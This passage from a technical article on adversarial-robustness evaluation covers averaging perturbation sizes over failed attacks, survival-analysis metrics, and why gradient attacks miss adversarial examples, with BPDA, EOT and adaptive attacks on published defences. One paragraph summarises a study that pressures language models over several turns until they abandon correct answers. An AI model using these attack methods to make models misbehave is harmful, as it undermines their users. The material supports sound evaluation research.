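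An evaluator who then measures the ℓ2 distance between an original MNIST digit and the returned mid-grey image gets about 0.5 × √784 = 14, because nearly every pixel of the digit is fully black or fully white and so lies 0.5 from mid-grey. Carlini and Wagner's successful attacks on MNIST had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.76 with randomly chosen target classes. Counting a few percent of failures at 14 would raise such a mean noticeably, but it would still look plausible, whereas counting them at 10¹⁰ would make it absurd.

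Rerunning the model on the returned images doesn't reliably expose the problem, because the model assigns the grey image to some class, say "8". If any wrong answer counts as success, the grey image passes as a successful attack on every digit except the eights. The evaluator also has to check the distance or look for the placeholder.

Other code might return the original image after a failure, which gives a distance of 0. Foolbox also uses 0 for inputs that need no attack, so an input on which the attack failed would look like one of the easiest in the test set.

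### One example, several averages

Suppose an evaluator attacks two models on the same ten inputs, which both models initially classify correctly, and searches up to a distance of 4. On model A, the attack finds adversarial examples at a distance of 1 for six inputs and 3 for the other four. On model B, it finds them at a distance of 1 for the same six inputs and finds none for the other four.

The mean for A is 1.8 and its median is 1. B's figures depend on what the evaluator does with the four failures:

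| Value used for B's failures | Mean for B | Median for B |
|---|---|---|
| None (left out) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The search limit, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Distance to a grey placeholder, 14 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Infinity | Infinite | 1 |

Against this search, B did at least as well as A on every input and better on four. B still looks weaker when the failures are left out, with an average perturbation size of 1.0 against A's 1.8, because this removes the inputs on which B did best.

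The mean over successes can also move in the wrong direction when the attack improves. Suppose a better search breaks one more of B's inputs, at a distance of 3. The mean over successes rises from 1.0 to 1.29, so B appears more robust even though the attack now succeeds on more inputs. With failures set to the limit, the mean correctly falls from 2.2 to 2.1.

### When the weaker attack seems to need smaller changes

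The same distortion affects comparisons between attacks on one model. A stronger attack's average includes the hard inputs it broke, which are missing from the average of an attack that broke only the easy ones. The weaker attack can therefore have the smaller average perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner's results contain a clear case. They tested seven loss functions on MNIST, requiring the attack to produce a particular wrong digit, and they chose as the target the easiest wrong digit for each image, a random one or the hardest. For two of the losses, with the same method of keeping pixels in the valid range, the mean ℓ2 distances and success rates were:

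| Loss function | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₂, based on the model's probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₆, based on the scores before they become probabilities | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

With f₆, the mean distance roughly triples as the target gets harder. With f₂, it falls by about a third, to less than half the f₆ mean for the hardest target. The f₂ loss is very unlikely to have become the more precise of the two, because it needed more than twice the distance of f₆ when the target was easy and most attacks with either loss succeeded. For the hardest target, its success rate had dropped to 18%, and the images still counted in the mean were presumably those that needed little change.

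An attack that often fails can also have a high mean. When Carlini and Wagner combined f₂ with a different method of keeping pixels valid, the mean for the hardest target was 18.90, at a success rate of 53%. A poor attack can succeed with changes much larger than necessary, which raises its mean. Without the success rate, a reader can't tell which effect dominates.

Carlini and Wagner print the success rate beside every mean and say in their table captions that the means cover successful attacks only. Readers can therefore discount a mean such as the 0.34 for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, which averages only about ten images because the attack succeeded on 1% of 1,000.

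*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced FAB, follows the same convention and also leaves out inputs that the model misclassified from the start. The paper states this clearly, but its table of means has no column for success rates. For the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, the table gives a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.12 for FAB. On those numbers, the older attack needs changes about 60% larger than FAB's.

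A separate table in the paper gives the accuracy under each attack at five budgets. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 88.8% of the images survived at a distance of 1, 77.6% at 1.5, 64.4% at 2, 53.8% at 2.5 and 46.8% at 3. If the attack had eventually broken every image, its mean would be at least 2.1. The published mean of 1.76 must therefore omit failures, assuming that both tables describe the same runs. Successes beyond 3 would raise the mean quickly, so the attack can have broken at most about 20% of the images at those distances and must have failed completely on more than a quarter. FAB, run with 100 restarts, had broken every image by 2.5.

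One fix is to compare two attacks only on the inputs that both broke. In the ten-input example, this gives a mean of 1 for both models, which is accurate for those six inputs. But the mean then covers only easy inputs, and the shared set shrinks with every weak attack the evaluator adds.

### Medians

The median stays finite when failures count as infinite distances, as long as the attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs. The evaluator sorts all the distances from smallest to largest, with the failures last, and takes the middle value. As *AttackBench* points out, this is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

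In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) use the median perturbation size over all tested samples for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Their attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, its median ℓ2 distance was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

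Croce and Hein's accuracies for the same model give similar medians. Accuracy falls to 50% at a distance of roughly 2.8 under Carlini and Wagner's attack and about 1.14 under FAB. The ratio between these distances is about 2.5, not 1.6, because the medians count the failures that the means left out.

If half or more of the searches fail, no finite median exists. In some of these cases, Brendel and colleagues print a dash, explaining that two attacks, SparseFool and SaliencyMap, did not always find enough adversarial examples for an overall score. In their graphs, they omit the line for any attack with a success rate below 50%. Omitting the result is better than reporting a median over only the successful searches, which would have the same fault as the mean. However, they report an untargeted ℓ0 median of exactly 1.00000 for SparseFool on all five models tested, which on their scale means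 changing the entire image. Because SparseFool is designed to change few pixels, this looks more like a placeholder for failed searches than a measurement.

Low success rates can come from an attack's implementation. Brendel and colleagues report success close to 100% for their attack, but *AttackBench* measured 38% on CIFAR-10 for Foolbox's version under both ℓ1 and ℓ2, with no limit on the size of the change. A large enough change can fool any ordinary classifier, so those failures must come from the search.

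The median also doesn't depend on how large the values above the middle are. Models A and B both have a median of 1, and they would still tie if no perturbation could fool B on its other four inputs.

Like failed searches, initially misclassified inputs can shift a median or mean. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and each input it misclassifies counts as a distance of 0. The median over all inputs is then the 37.5th percentile of the distances for initially correct inputs. Carlini and Wagner note that with such a model, an attack that can choose the easiest target needs no change in 20% of cases. They used only initially correct images for ImageNet, but the first 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 model was about 80% accurate, and the mean ℓ2 distance for the easiest target was 0.17. If that mean includes the zeros, the mean for initially correct images is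 about 0.21.

### Failures as censored values

Statisticians call a measurement censored if they know only that it exceeds some limit. In a five-year medical study, a patient who is alive at the end has a survival time of more than five years. Leaving such patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and so would recording their survival time as exactly five years. The failures on model B are similar, since the attack searched perturbations up to size 4 and found none that worked.

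Any estimate of the ordinary mean from such data requires an assumption about the distances beyond the limit. The evaluator can instead calculate the mean up to the limit L, which counts every distance above L, including those never found, as L. For B, this mean is the 2.2 in the table.

The same number is an area on a graph. Scionis and colleagues define the robustness curve ρ(ε) as the share of inputs for which the distance found is greater than ε. An input with distance d adds 1/n to the height of the curve until ε reaches d, and nothing after that. Up to L it therefore contributes an area of min(d, L)/n, and adding up all n inputs gives

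∫₀ᴸ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σᵢ min(dᵢ, L).

B's curve has a height of 1 up to a distance of 1, then 0.4 from there to 4, so its area is 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. A's curve stays at 0.4 only until 3, so its area is 1.8.

An evaluator can estimate this area from fixed-budget attacks as well, by measuring robust accuracy at several budgets and joining the points with straight lines. Croce and Hein could not give a mean distance for PGD, because PGD doesn't try to minimize the distance. Their published accuracies nevertheless determine an approximate area. The last column below gives that area up to an ℓ2 distance of 3 on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, divided by the clean accuracy of 98.5% so that it is a mean over initially correct images:

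| Attack | Published mean over successes | Surviving at 3 | Approximate mean up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, which stops at the first error it finds | 4.95 | 84.6% | 2.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 46.8% | 2.3 |
| PGD, 100 restarts | None | 13.4% | 2.1 |
| Linear Region Attack | 1.25 | 0.0% | 1.2 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 1.12 | 0.0% | 1.1 |

The results for the two attacks that succeeded on every image barely change. Their areas are slightly low because straight lines cut across the rounded part of the curve between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack falls from near the Linear Region Attack to behind PGD.

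The mean up to a limit L depends on L. If the evaluator stops at 3, models A and B tie at 1.8. If the search had continued to 10 and still found nothing on B's four unbroken inputs, B's mean would be 4.6, so two models are comparable only at the same L. *AttackBench*, which compares attacks on one model at a time, sets L at the smallest budget at which its attacks together have broken every input. An attack that finds nothing by then gets the largest possible area, the clean accuracy times L. The curve also starts at the clean accuracy, so *AttackBench* warns against comparing raw areas between models.

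McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose instead to stop the area where accuracy falls below the lowest useful level, since robustness below that level has no practical value. With a threshold of 50%, the areas for A and B both stop at a distance of 1, and B's failures don't affect the result. With 25%, their suggested default for ten classes, A's area stops at 3, but B's curve never drops below 40%, so B's failures do affect the result. Their measure avoids the problem of failed searches only if the attack succeeds often enough to push accuracy below the threshold.

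### Searches that stop at different limits

So far every search has had the same limit. Suppose instead that an evaluator attacks ten initially correct inputs at gradually increasing budgets. Four break at a budget of 1. Two others survive up to 2, when their searches run out of time. Two break at 3, and the last two survive to 4.

Dropping the two interrupted inputs would discard the fact that both survived to 2, by which point four other inputs had already broken.

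The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses each input for as long as its search lasted. At every distance dⱼ where some input breaks, it takes the number that break there, eⱼ, and divides it by the number still under test just before, rⱼ. The estimated share surviving beyond ε is

S(ε) = ∏ (1 − eⱼ / rⱼ), taken over all dⱼ ≤ ε.

In the example, four of ten inputs break at size 1, so the estimated fraction still unbroken is 0.6. At size 3, two of the four inputs still under test break, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.3. The mean up to size 4 is the area under this curve, 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.5.

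If all searches share one limit, the estimator gives the ordinary robustness curve. For B it gives 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. It is therefore unnecessary for most benchmark evaluations. It helps with unfinished runs if the interrupted inputs resemble those still being tested. If the time limit mostly cut off hard inputs, the estimate will be too low. Counting the interrupted inputs as surviving up to 4 gives 2.6, which is less precise but is an upper bound even without that assumption.

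The evaluator also needs to know the distance up to which the interrupted search was complete. For an attack that tries increasing budgets, this is the largest budget it finished trying. A minimum-norm attack like Carlini and Wagner's doesn't search outwards from the original image, so if it crashes before its first success, it hasn't completed the search up to any distance. That input is censored at 0 and adds no information to the estimate.

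### Survival analysis in robustness research

Researchers have applied survival methods to adversarial attacks, but mostly to measure something other than perturbation size. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) model the time an attack takes to cause an error. They say that very little such work exists in machine learning. Their expected survival time is the area under the survival curve up to the latest observed time, which is the mean up to a limit, measured in seconds instead of distance. They treat perturbation size as one of the factors that may lengthen or shorten that time.

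This choice of axis affects what counts as robust. Meyers and colleagues found that deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they take longer to run. A model can score well on attack time by being slow. Slowness may hinder an attacker who pays for computing, but it doesn't make adversarial examples rarer or farther from the original inputs.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, count turns of conversation. They took questions that nine language models had initially answered correctly, followed each with up to eight messages meant to shake the answer, and recorded the turn at which the model first gave way. Conversations still correct after eight turns are censored. The survival curve is a product like Kaplan and Meier's,

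S(t) = ∏ (1 − h(u)), for turns u = 1 to t,

where h(u) is the probability of giving way at turn u after holding out until then. A constant 10% risk per turn, for example, would leave 43% of conversations correct after eight. Li and colleagues compared several ways of predicting this risk from the conversation. The best-calibrated were accelerated failure time models, in which each factor stretches or compresses the time to failure. They had about half the prediction error of Cox models, the usual choice in medicine, in which each factor multiplies the risk by a constant amount. Tests showed that some important factors, such as an abrupt change of subject, broke the Cox models' assumption.

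### A missed example is not a survivor

In the medical study, a patient who is alive after five years has survived at least that long. Similarly, a conversation that is still correct after eight challenges has withstood those eight, though other challenges might have succeeded. But nobody directly observes the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so when a search fails, the true distance could be any value, even one far below the search limit. For B's four inputs, "greater than 4" is the result of the search, and it is true of the inputs themselves only if the search missed no adversarial examples within that distance.

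Croce and Hein's MNIST results show how wrong the assumption can be. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 234 of 500 images (46.8%) at an ℓ2 distance of 3. FAB broke all 500 within 2.5, and all but one within 2, so recording "greater than 3" for any of those 234 images would have been false. The mean up to 3 handles the failures correctly as arithmetic, but for Carlini and Wagner's attack it is still about twice the value that FAB established.

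When failures are set to the limit L, the measured mean up to L can't be lower than the true one on the inputs tested, just as measured robust accuracy can't be lower than true robust accuracy. This is because every distance found is at least the true distance, and a failure counts as L, the largest value allowed. The mean over successes can be too low or too high. If B's four unbroken inputs have no adversarial example within 4, the true mean up to 4 is 2.2, so the mean over successes, 1.0, is far too low. It is too high if the search missed adversarial examples at 0.5 for those four inputs, because the true mean is then 0.8.

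In that second case, B is the weaker model, at 0.8 against at most 1.8 for A. The mean over successes would have ranked the two correctly, but only by accident, while the more careful calculation would have ranked them incorrectly. A confidence interval around the Kaplan-Meier curve would not reveal the error, because it accounts only for chance in the choice of inputs.

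## Why gradient searches miss adversarial examples, and how often

A missed adversarial example raises measured robust accuracy even when the evaluator counts and averages carefully. An input is vulnerable if the model classifies it correctly but some change within the budget would cause an error. The miss rate is the share of vulnerable inputs for which the attack fails to find such a change. In the running example, 420 of the 1,000 images were vulnerable and the attack missed 20 of them, so its miss rate was 4.8%.

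Evaluators seldom know the miss rate, because they would have to know which of the inputs that survived the attack are vulnerable. But they know a good deal about why searches miss, and a program can detect signs of many of the causes.

### Vanishing and misleading gradients

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Simple rounding can produce it. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss, which most attacks try to increase, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the correct class leads its only serious rival by m, the loss is

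log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

A lead of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067. A lead of 20 gives about 0.000000002, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. The computed gradient is then zero or badly rounded. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still work if it were accurate. If the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change, and the evaluator sees a confident, correct answer at every step, just as with a robust image.

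Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, so it can't remove an adversarial example. But it increases the gap between the top two scores from, say, 2 to 20, which may be enough to stop a gradient search from finding the example.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in undefended networks. On one small CIFAR-10 network, PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 reduced accuracy to 6.26%. When they reran the failed searches with a loss that targeted the second most likely class, which keeps the loss large, accuracy fell to 0.10%. They had given the original attack extra random starts to match the added computation. The problem can also distort comparisons between models. Under PGD, a network with layers 16 times as wide appeared 10.14 percentage points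 more robust than the narrow version. Correcting the gradients reduced the difference to 0.41 points.

Some defences contain a step that has no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, and a small change to the input usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged. One remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real step when computing the model's output but substitutes a smooth function, often one that returns its input, when computing the gradient.

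Ordinary networks have a milder version of the same problem. Many of their units output zero for any negative signal, so the gradient through them is then zero, even though a perturbation may switch them on. Lee and Chandrakasan found that a single fast-gradient step of 8/255 switched on 7.73% of these units. The effect on PGD was usually about a percentage point or less, since PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The effect on the one-step attack could be large. Smoothing the units lowered one network's accuracy under that attack from 49.74% to 39.69% on photographs of house numbers.

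A gradient can also be accurate at one point but useless a tiny distance away. The defence of Xiao and colleagues keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so the loss jumps whenever that set of signals changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated the general slope around the image from 20,000 small random changes to it. With 100 steps of PGD along these smoothed gradients, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

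### A loss that rewards the wrong change

Even with perfect gradients, a search can fail if increasing its loss doesn't lead to a wrong answer. Pang and colleagues' 2020 defence trains the network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. On the version without adversarial training, which the earlier comparison of attacks also used, Auto-PGD mostly failed with the cross-entropy loss but succeeded on every image with a different loss. Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to the target points as their loss and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

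They distinguish a loss that is hard to increase from one that is inconsistent, meaning that even its highest value may not correspond to a successful attack. One defence they studied pairs a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class flags it. The designers had tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting each wrong class in turn, along with that class's detector, reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

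With this failure, unlike a vanished gradient, the loss may rise smoothly and level off, so the search appears to be working even though the model still gives the right answer.

### Steps that are too small or too few

Pang and colleagues' earlier defence, from 2019, trains several networks to disagree with one another and combines their predictions. They tested it with ten steps of ε/10. Starting from the original image, such a search can move a pixel by the full budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.01:

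| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack on the survivors | 0% |

Almost half of the apparent robustness came from the step size alone. The changes that cut accuracy to 7% used existing methods, although the final attack didn't exist when the defence appeared.

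Steps can also be too large. Under ℓ∞, a step of 2ε moves every pixel to one end of its permitted range, wherever it started, so the search never tests values in between.

Some models take more steps to attack than others, so using a fixed number of steps can make them look more robust than they are. Lee and Chandrakasan compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. After five steps of PGD, the strongly penalized network kept 7.11% accuracy and the other kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, the strongly penalized network was also below 0.1%. An evaluator who stopped at five steps could have concluded that this network was more robust, when it only took more steps to attack.

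### Ignored randomness

If a model adds fresh noise each time it runs, each step of the search uses the gradient of a slightly different model, so the loss rises and falls without much progress. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise before each step.

An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness during the search. A defence called Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's answers. Its designers averaged the finished adversarial examples from several ordinary attacks, which worked no better than the attacks alone. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, which reduced accuracy from 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the blending scored 42.5%, so the defence had added almost no robustness.

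Randomness can therefore hide adversarial examples from an attack that doesn't average, as well as producing the chance errors described earlier.

### Discarded successes and faulty code

Some searches find an adversarial example but fail to report it because the program returns the last point instead of the best one. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries of the time: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. When they repeated the original evaluation of Xiao and colleagues' defence on 100 images, 67% of the images withstood the attack. But on 23% of the 100 images, the search had found an adversarial example and discarded it. Keeping those examples would have lowered the survival rate from 67% to about 44% without any extra search steps.

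Relatedly, AutoAttack returned the original image after a failure. This does no harm when the evaluator tests only the attacked model. But someone who tests a second model on the returned images will overestimate its robustness, because the images from failed attacks are unchanged.

Other faults crash the program, and *AttackBench* lists several. The original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack can try to read past the end of a list. Crashes are visible, but a search that discards its result looks like one that finished and found nothing.

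### Detecting the causes automatically

Pintor and colleagues turned six of these causes into checks that a program can run on each image:

| Cause | What the program checks | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient unavailable | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | At 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average | Averaging, as in EOT |
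| Discarded success | An earlier point fools the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best point |
| Search stopped too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on a substitute | The example fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Search trapped | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

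Before the full run, the evaluator checks a few images for unavailable gradients and unstable losses, since either would make the run a waste of time. After the attack, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, early stopping and substitutes. If the evaluator finds none of these and the attack still fails, the next step is to try again without a limit on ε.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, ran both versions of Auto-PGD, and then repaired the original attacks as the checks suggested. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent:

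| Defence | Original attack | Better of two Auto-PGD attacks | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which makes the model's scores extreme | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Strongest signals only (Xiao and colleagues) | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector that tests an image's response to noise | 77 | 3 | 1 |
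| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep Neural Rejection, with an extra class for attacks | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one check. The two control models, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 48% robust accuracy, triggered none. The results in the Auto-PGD column also depend on choosing the right loss. Robust accuracy on the distilled model was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the alternative loss. On the noise-based detector, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the alternative.

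These are strong results for finding known faults. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because earlier work had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, so the experiment provides less evidence about faults that nobody has described. Each figure also comes from only 100 images, so differences of a few points are unreliable, and two controls are too few to estimate how often the checks raise false alarms. A person still has to change the loss or design an attack for the whole defence. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, where passing every test doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

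The check for early stopping uses the loss curve, but reading more into such curves is risky. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD searches on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. At an ε of 0.1, two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%. At an ε of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. This gap is only weak evidence that networks with similar curves can differ in robustness, because the curves were recorded at the smaller ε.

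Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At an ε of 0.1, the average similarity between successive gradients early in the search (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other. Gradients that keep changing direction may be a reason to check the attack, but these two networks were almost equally robust.

### Attacks designed for one defence

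Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid these mistakes without manual tuning. It fixes its settings in advance and adjusts the step size automatically as it runs. It lowered almost all the published robustness figures that they rechecked, but some defences need an attack designed specifically for them.

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences from leading conferences, reducing each one's accuracy well below the claimed figure. Most of the designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. Some had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' attempts. When contacted, the designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

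Croce and Hein had also tested four of the thirteen defences, and AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of them. Xiao and colleagues' defence appears to be one of the two, since AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy and the attack using smoothed gradients left it with 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can replace attacks designed by hand, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

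A defence tested in 2026 fits that description closely. It gives the network 20 outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one genuine and one dummy for each class. Training steers adversarial examples towards the dummy output of their correct class. If an adversarial image of a cat gets its highest score on the dummy "cat" output, the defence still reports "cat", which is correct.

An ordinary attack tries to raise any output above the genuine "cat" output, and the easiest one to raise is the dummy "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built a loss that pushes down both. With z and z′ for the scores of the genuine and dummy outputs of the correct class, the loss is

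α · (cross-entropy for the genuine output) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy for the dummy output),

where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z − z′))) and the constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts. If the two scores are equal, α is 0.5 and the attack presses equally on both. If the dummy score is higher, most of the weight moves to the dummy output. The attack also divides all the scores by the gap between the two highest, which keeps the loss away from zero.

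On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the defence kept 60.64% accuracy under PGD and 56.80% under AutoAttack, but 26.42% under the stronger version of DAWA. Yu and colleagues also report 62.71%, 58.61% and 29.52% for what appears to be the same setting, without explaining the difference. AutoAttack's figure is about 30 points too high in both sets of results. More computing power doesn't explain the gap, because the stronger DAWA used 1,000 steps and AutoAttack used 4,900.

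The result concerns only defences with dummy classes. Yu and colleagues tested three ways of training one such defence on two datasets, and the gap ranged from 10 to 29 points. Their comparison lacks a simpler adaptive test, which would merge each pair of outputs by taking the higher score and run AutoAttack on the ten merged scores. If that worked as well, the lesson would be to attack the model's final answer rather than its internal outputs, and the special weighting would matter less. Pintor and colleagues' check for attacks on a substitute might also have caught the problem, since the ordinary attack fools the 20-output network but not the ten-class classifier built on it.

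### How large the measured misses are

An evaluator can calculate the exact miss rate only when another method has determined which inputs are vulnerable. Lee and Chandrakasan could do this for one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, because an exact solver had shown that its robust accuracy was 52.40%. PGD with five random starts measured 54.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for 2.56% of the test images. Correcting the gradients lowered the measured accuracy to 54.09%. The remaining 1.69 points must have causes that they had not identified.

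For most models the best available comparison is a stronger attack, which gives a lower limit on the miss rate. Suppose the model has clean accuracy c, the attack in question measures robust accuracy a, and the lowest value anyone has established is b. Then the attack missed at least

(a − b) / (c − b)

of the vulnerable inputs. If a later attack lowers b, this fraction can only rise. When c is unknown, setting it to 100% still gives a valid lower limit, and the table does so for the MNIST network and the two defences from 2019 and 2020:

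| Model | Attack | a | b | Miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network with an exact answer | PGD | 54.96% | 52.40% | 5.4% |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | PGD | 6.26% | 0.07% | 7.1% |
| Networks trained to disagree (2019) | PGD, original settings | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Dummy classes | AutoAttack | 58.61% | 29.52% | 49% |
| Strongest signals only (2020) | PGD, original settings | 67% | 9% | 64% |

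An average of these rates would be misleading. Researchers published the last three because the misses were so large, and the MNIST network is also unusual because its designers trained it to make its robustness easy to prove. Still, the table suggests that a competent attack may miss one vulnerable input in twenty on a model with no unusual design features, and can miss half on a model whose design happens to hinder it.

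### Different code for the same attack

*AttackBench* studies misses by comparing attacks. It ran 102 implementations from six libraries and the attacks' original authors, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. One of its measures is the success rate with no limit on ε, which should be 100% for any ordinary classifier.

Many implementations failed to find adversarial examples for some images. ART's version of DeepFool succeeded on 84.9% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2, and the ℓ∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on 86.2%. An ℓ0 attack called VFGA succeeded on 94.4% of images on CIFAR-10 but only 63.6% on ImageNet. Some of these failures may come from the cap on passes. The cap can't explain most of the failures of Foolbox's version of Brendel and colleagues' attack, which had the 38% success rate mentioned earlier. That attack used about 660 passes per image on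 average, and the average would have been above 1,200 if every failed search had run to the cap.

To compare attacks across all budgets, *AttackBench* first builds a hypothetical best attack by taking, for each input, the smallest distance that any implementation found. It then compares areas under the robustness curve. Let c be the clean accuracy, L the smallest budget at which the best attack has broken every input, A the area for the attack in question up to L, and A* the area for the best attack. The optimality score is

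(cL − A) / (cL − A*).

An attack that finds nothing within L scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every input scores 1. Suppose the pool's best distances for ten initially correct inputs are 1 for six, 2 for three and 4 for the last. Then L is 4 and A* is 1.6. An attack that breaks the first six at a distance of 1 and fails on the rest has an area of 2.2, so it scores (4 − 2.2) / (4 − 1.6) = 0.75.

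Two implementations of the same attack can have very different scores. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. The main difference was that ART's version starts five times by default and the original once, so ART's used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. Its low score reflects poor use of limited passes more than an inability to find adversarial examples, and the gap might be much smaller with unlimited computing.

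On ImageNet the original code was weaker, scoring 36.2% under ℓ2 compared with 95.9% for the version in the AdvLib library, which uses a different loss by default. A paper that reports using Auto-PGD should also give the library, version, loss and number of restarts, because these details can matter more than the choice of attack.

### The attack frontier and its blind spots

Scionis and colleagues call the robustness curve of the hypothetical best attack the attack frontier. Running a whole pool of attacks on every new model would take a lot of computation, so they looked for a combination that needs less and still comes close to the frontier. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds computation wherever it raises the average optimality score most per extra pass through the model. They used 17 models to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them.

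With 12,000 passes per image, the results on the 13 test models were:

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the usual ε | Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The gain is clearest under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the new combination reduced it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed at least 5.7% of the vulnerable images. With only 4,000 passes, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget on all 13 models. Under ℓ∞, which most published comparisons use, AutoAttack remained slightly better at the usual budget. The whole-curve comparison is a little rough because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it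 at ten budgets and joining the points.

On the test models, the 12,000-pass combinations scored above 98% of the frontier under every norm. This score measures closeness to the best result in the pool, which may be far from the true value. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Adding attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Against the dummy classes, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack all optimised the same unsuitable objective, and a hundred more attacks with that objective could have produced nearly the same wrong figure.

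The earlier example with ten inputs shows how far a score can fall. Suppose someone invents an attack that breaks nine of the inputs at a distance of 0.5 and the tenth at 1. The new L is 1, and no attack in the old pool had found an adversarial example closer than that. So the attack that scored 0.75 now scores 0, and the score of the whole old pool combined falls from 1 to 0.

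## Testing the attack and proving robustness input by input

Comparing attacks can't reveal adversarial examples that all of them miss. To learn whether an attack's failure is evidence of robustness, an evaluator can test the attack on inputs known to have adversarial examples, or try to prove that an input has none. Both take some effort, and a few easier checks, mostly reruns of the same attack under different settings, can often expose a faulty search first.

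### Sanity checks

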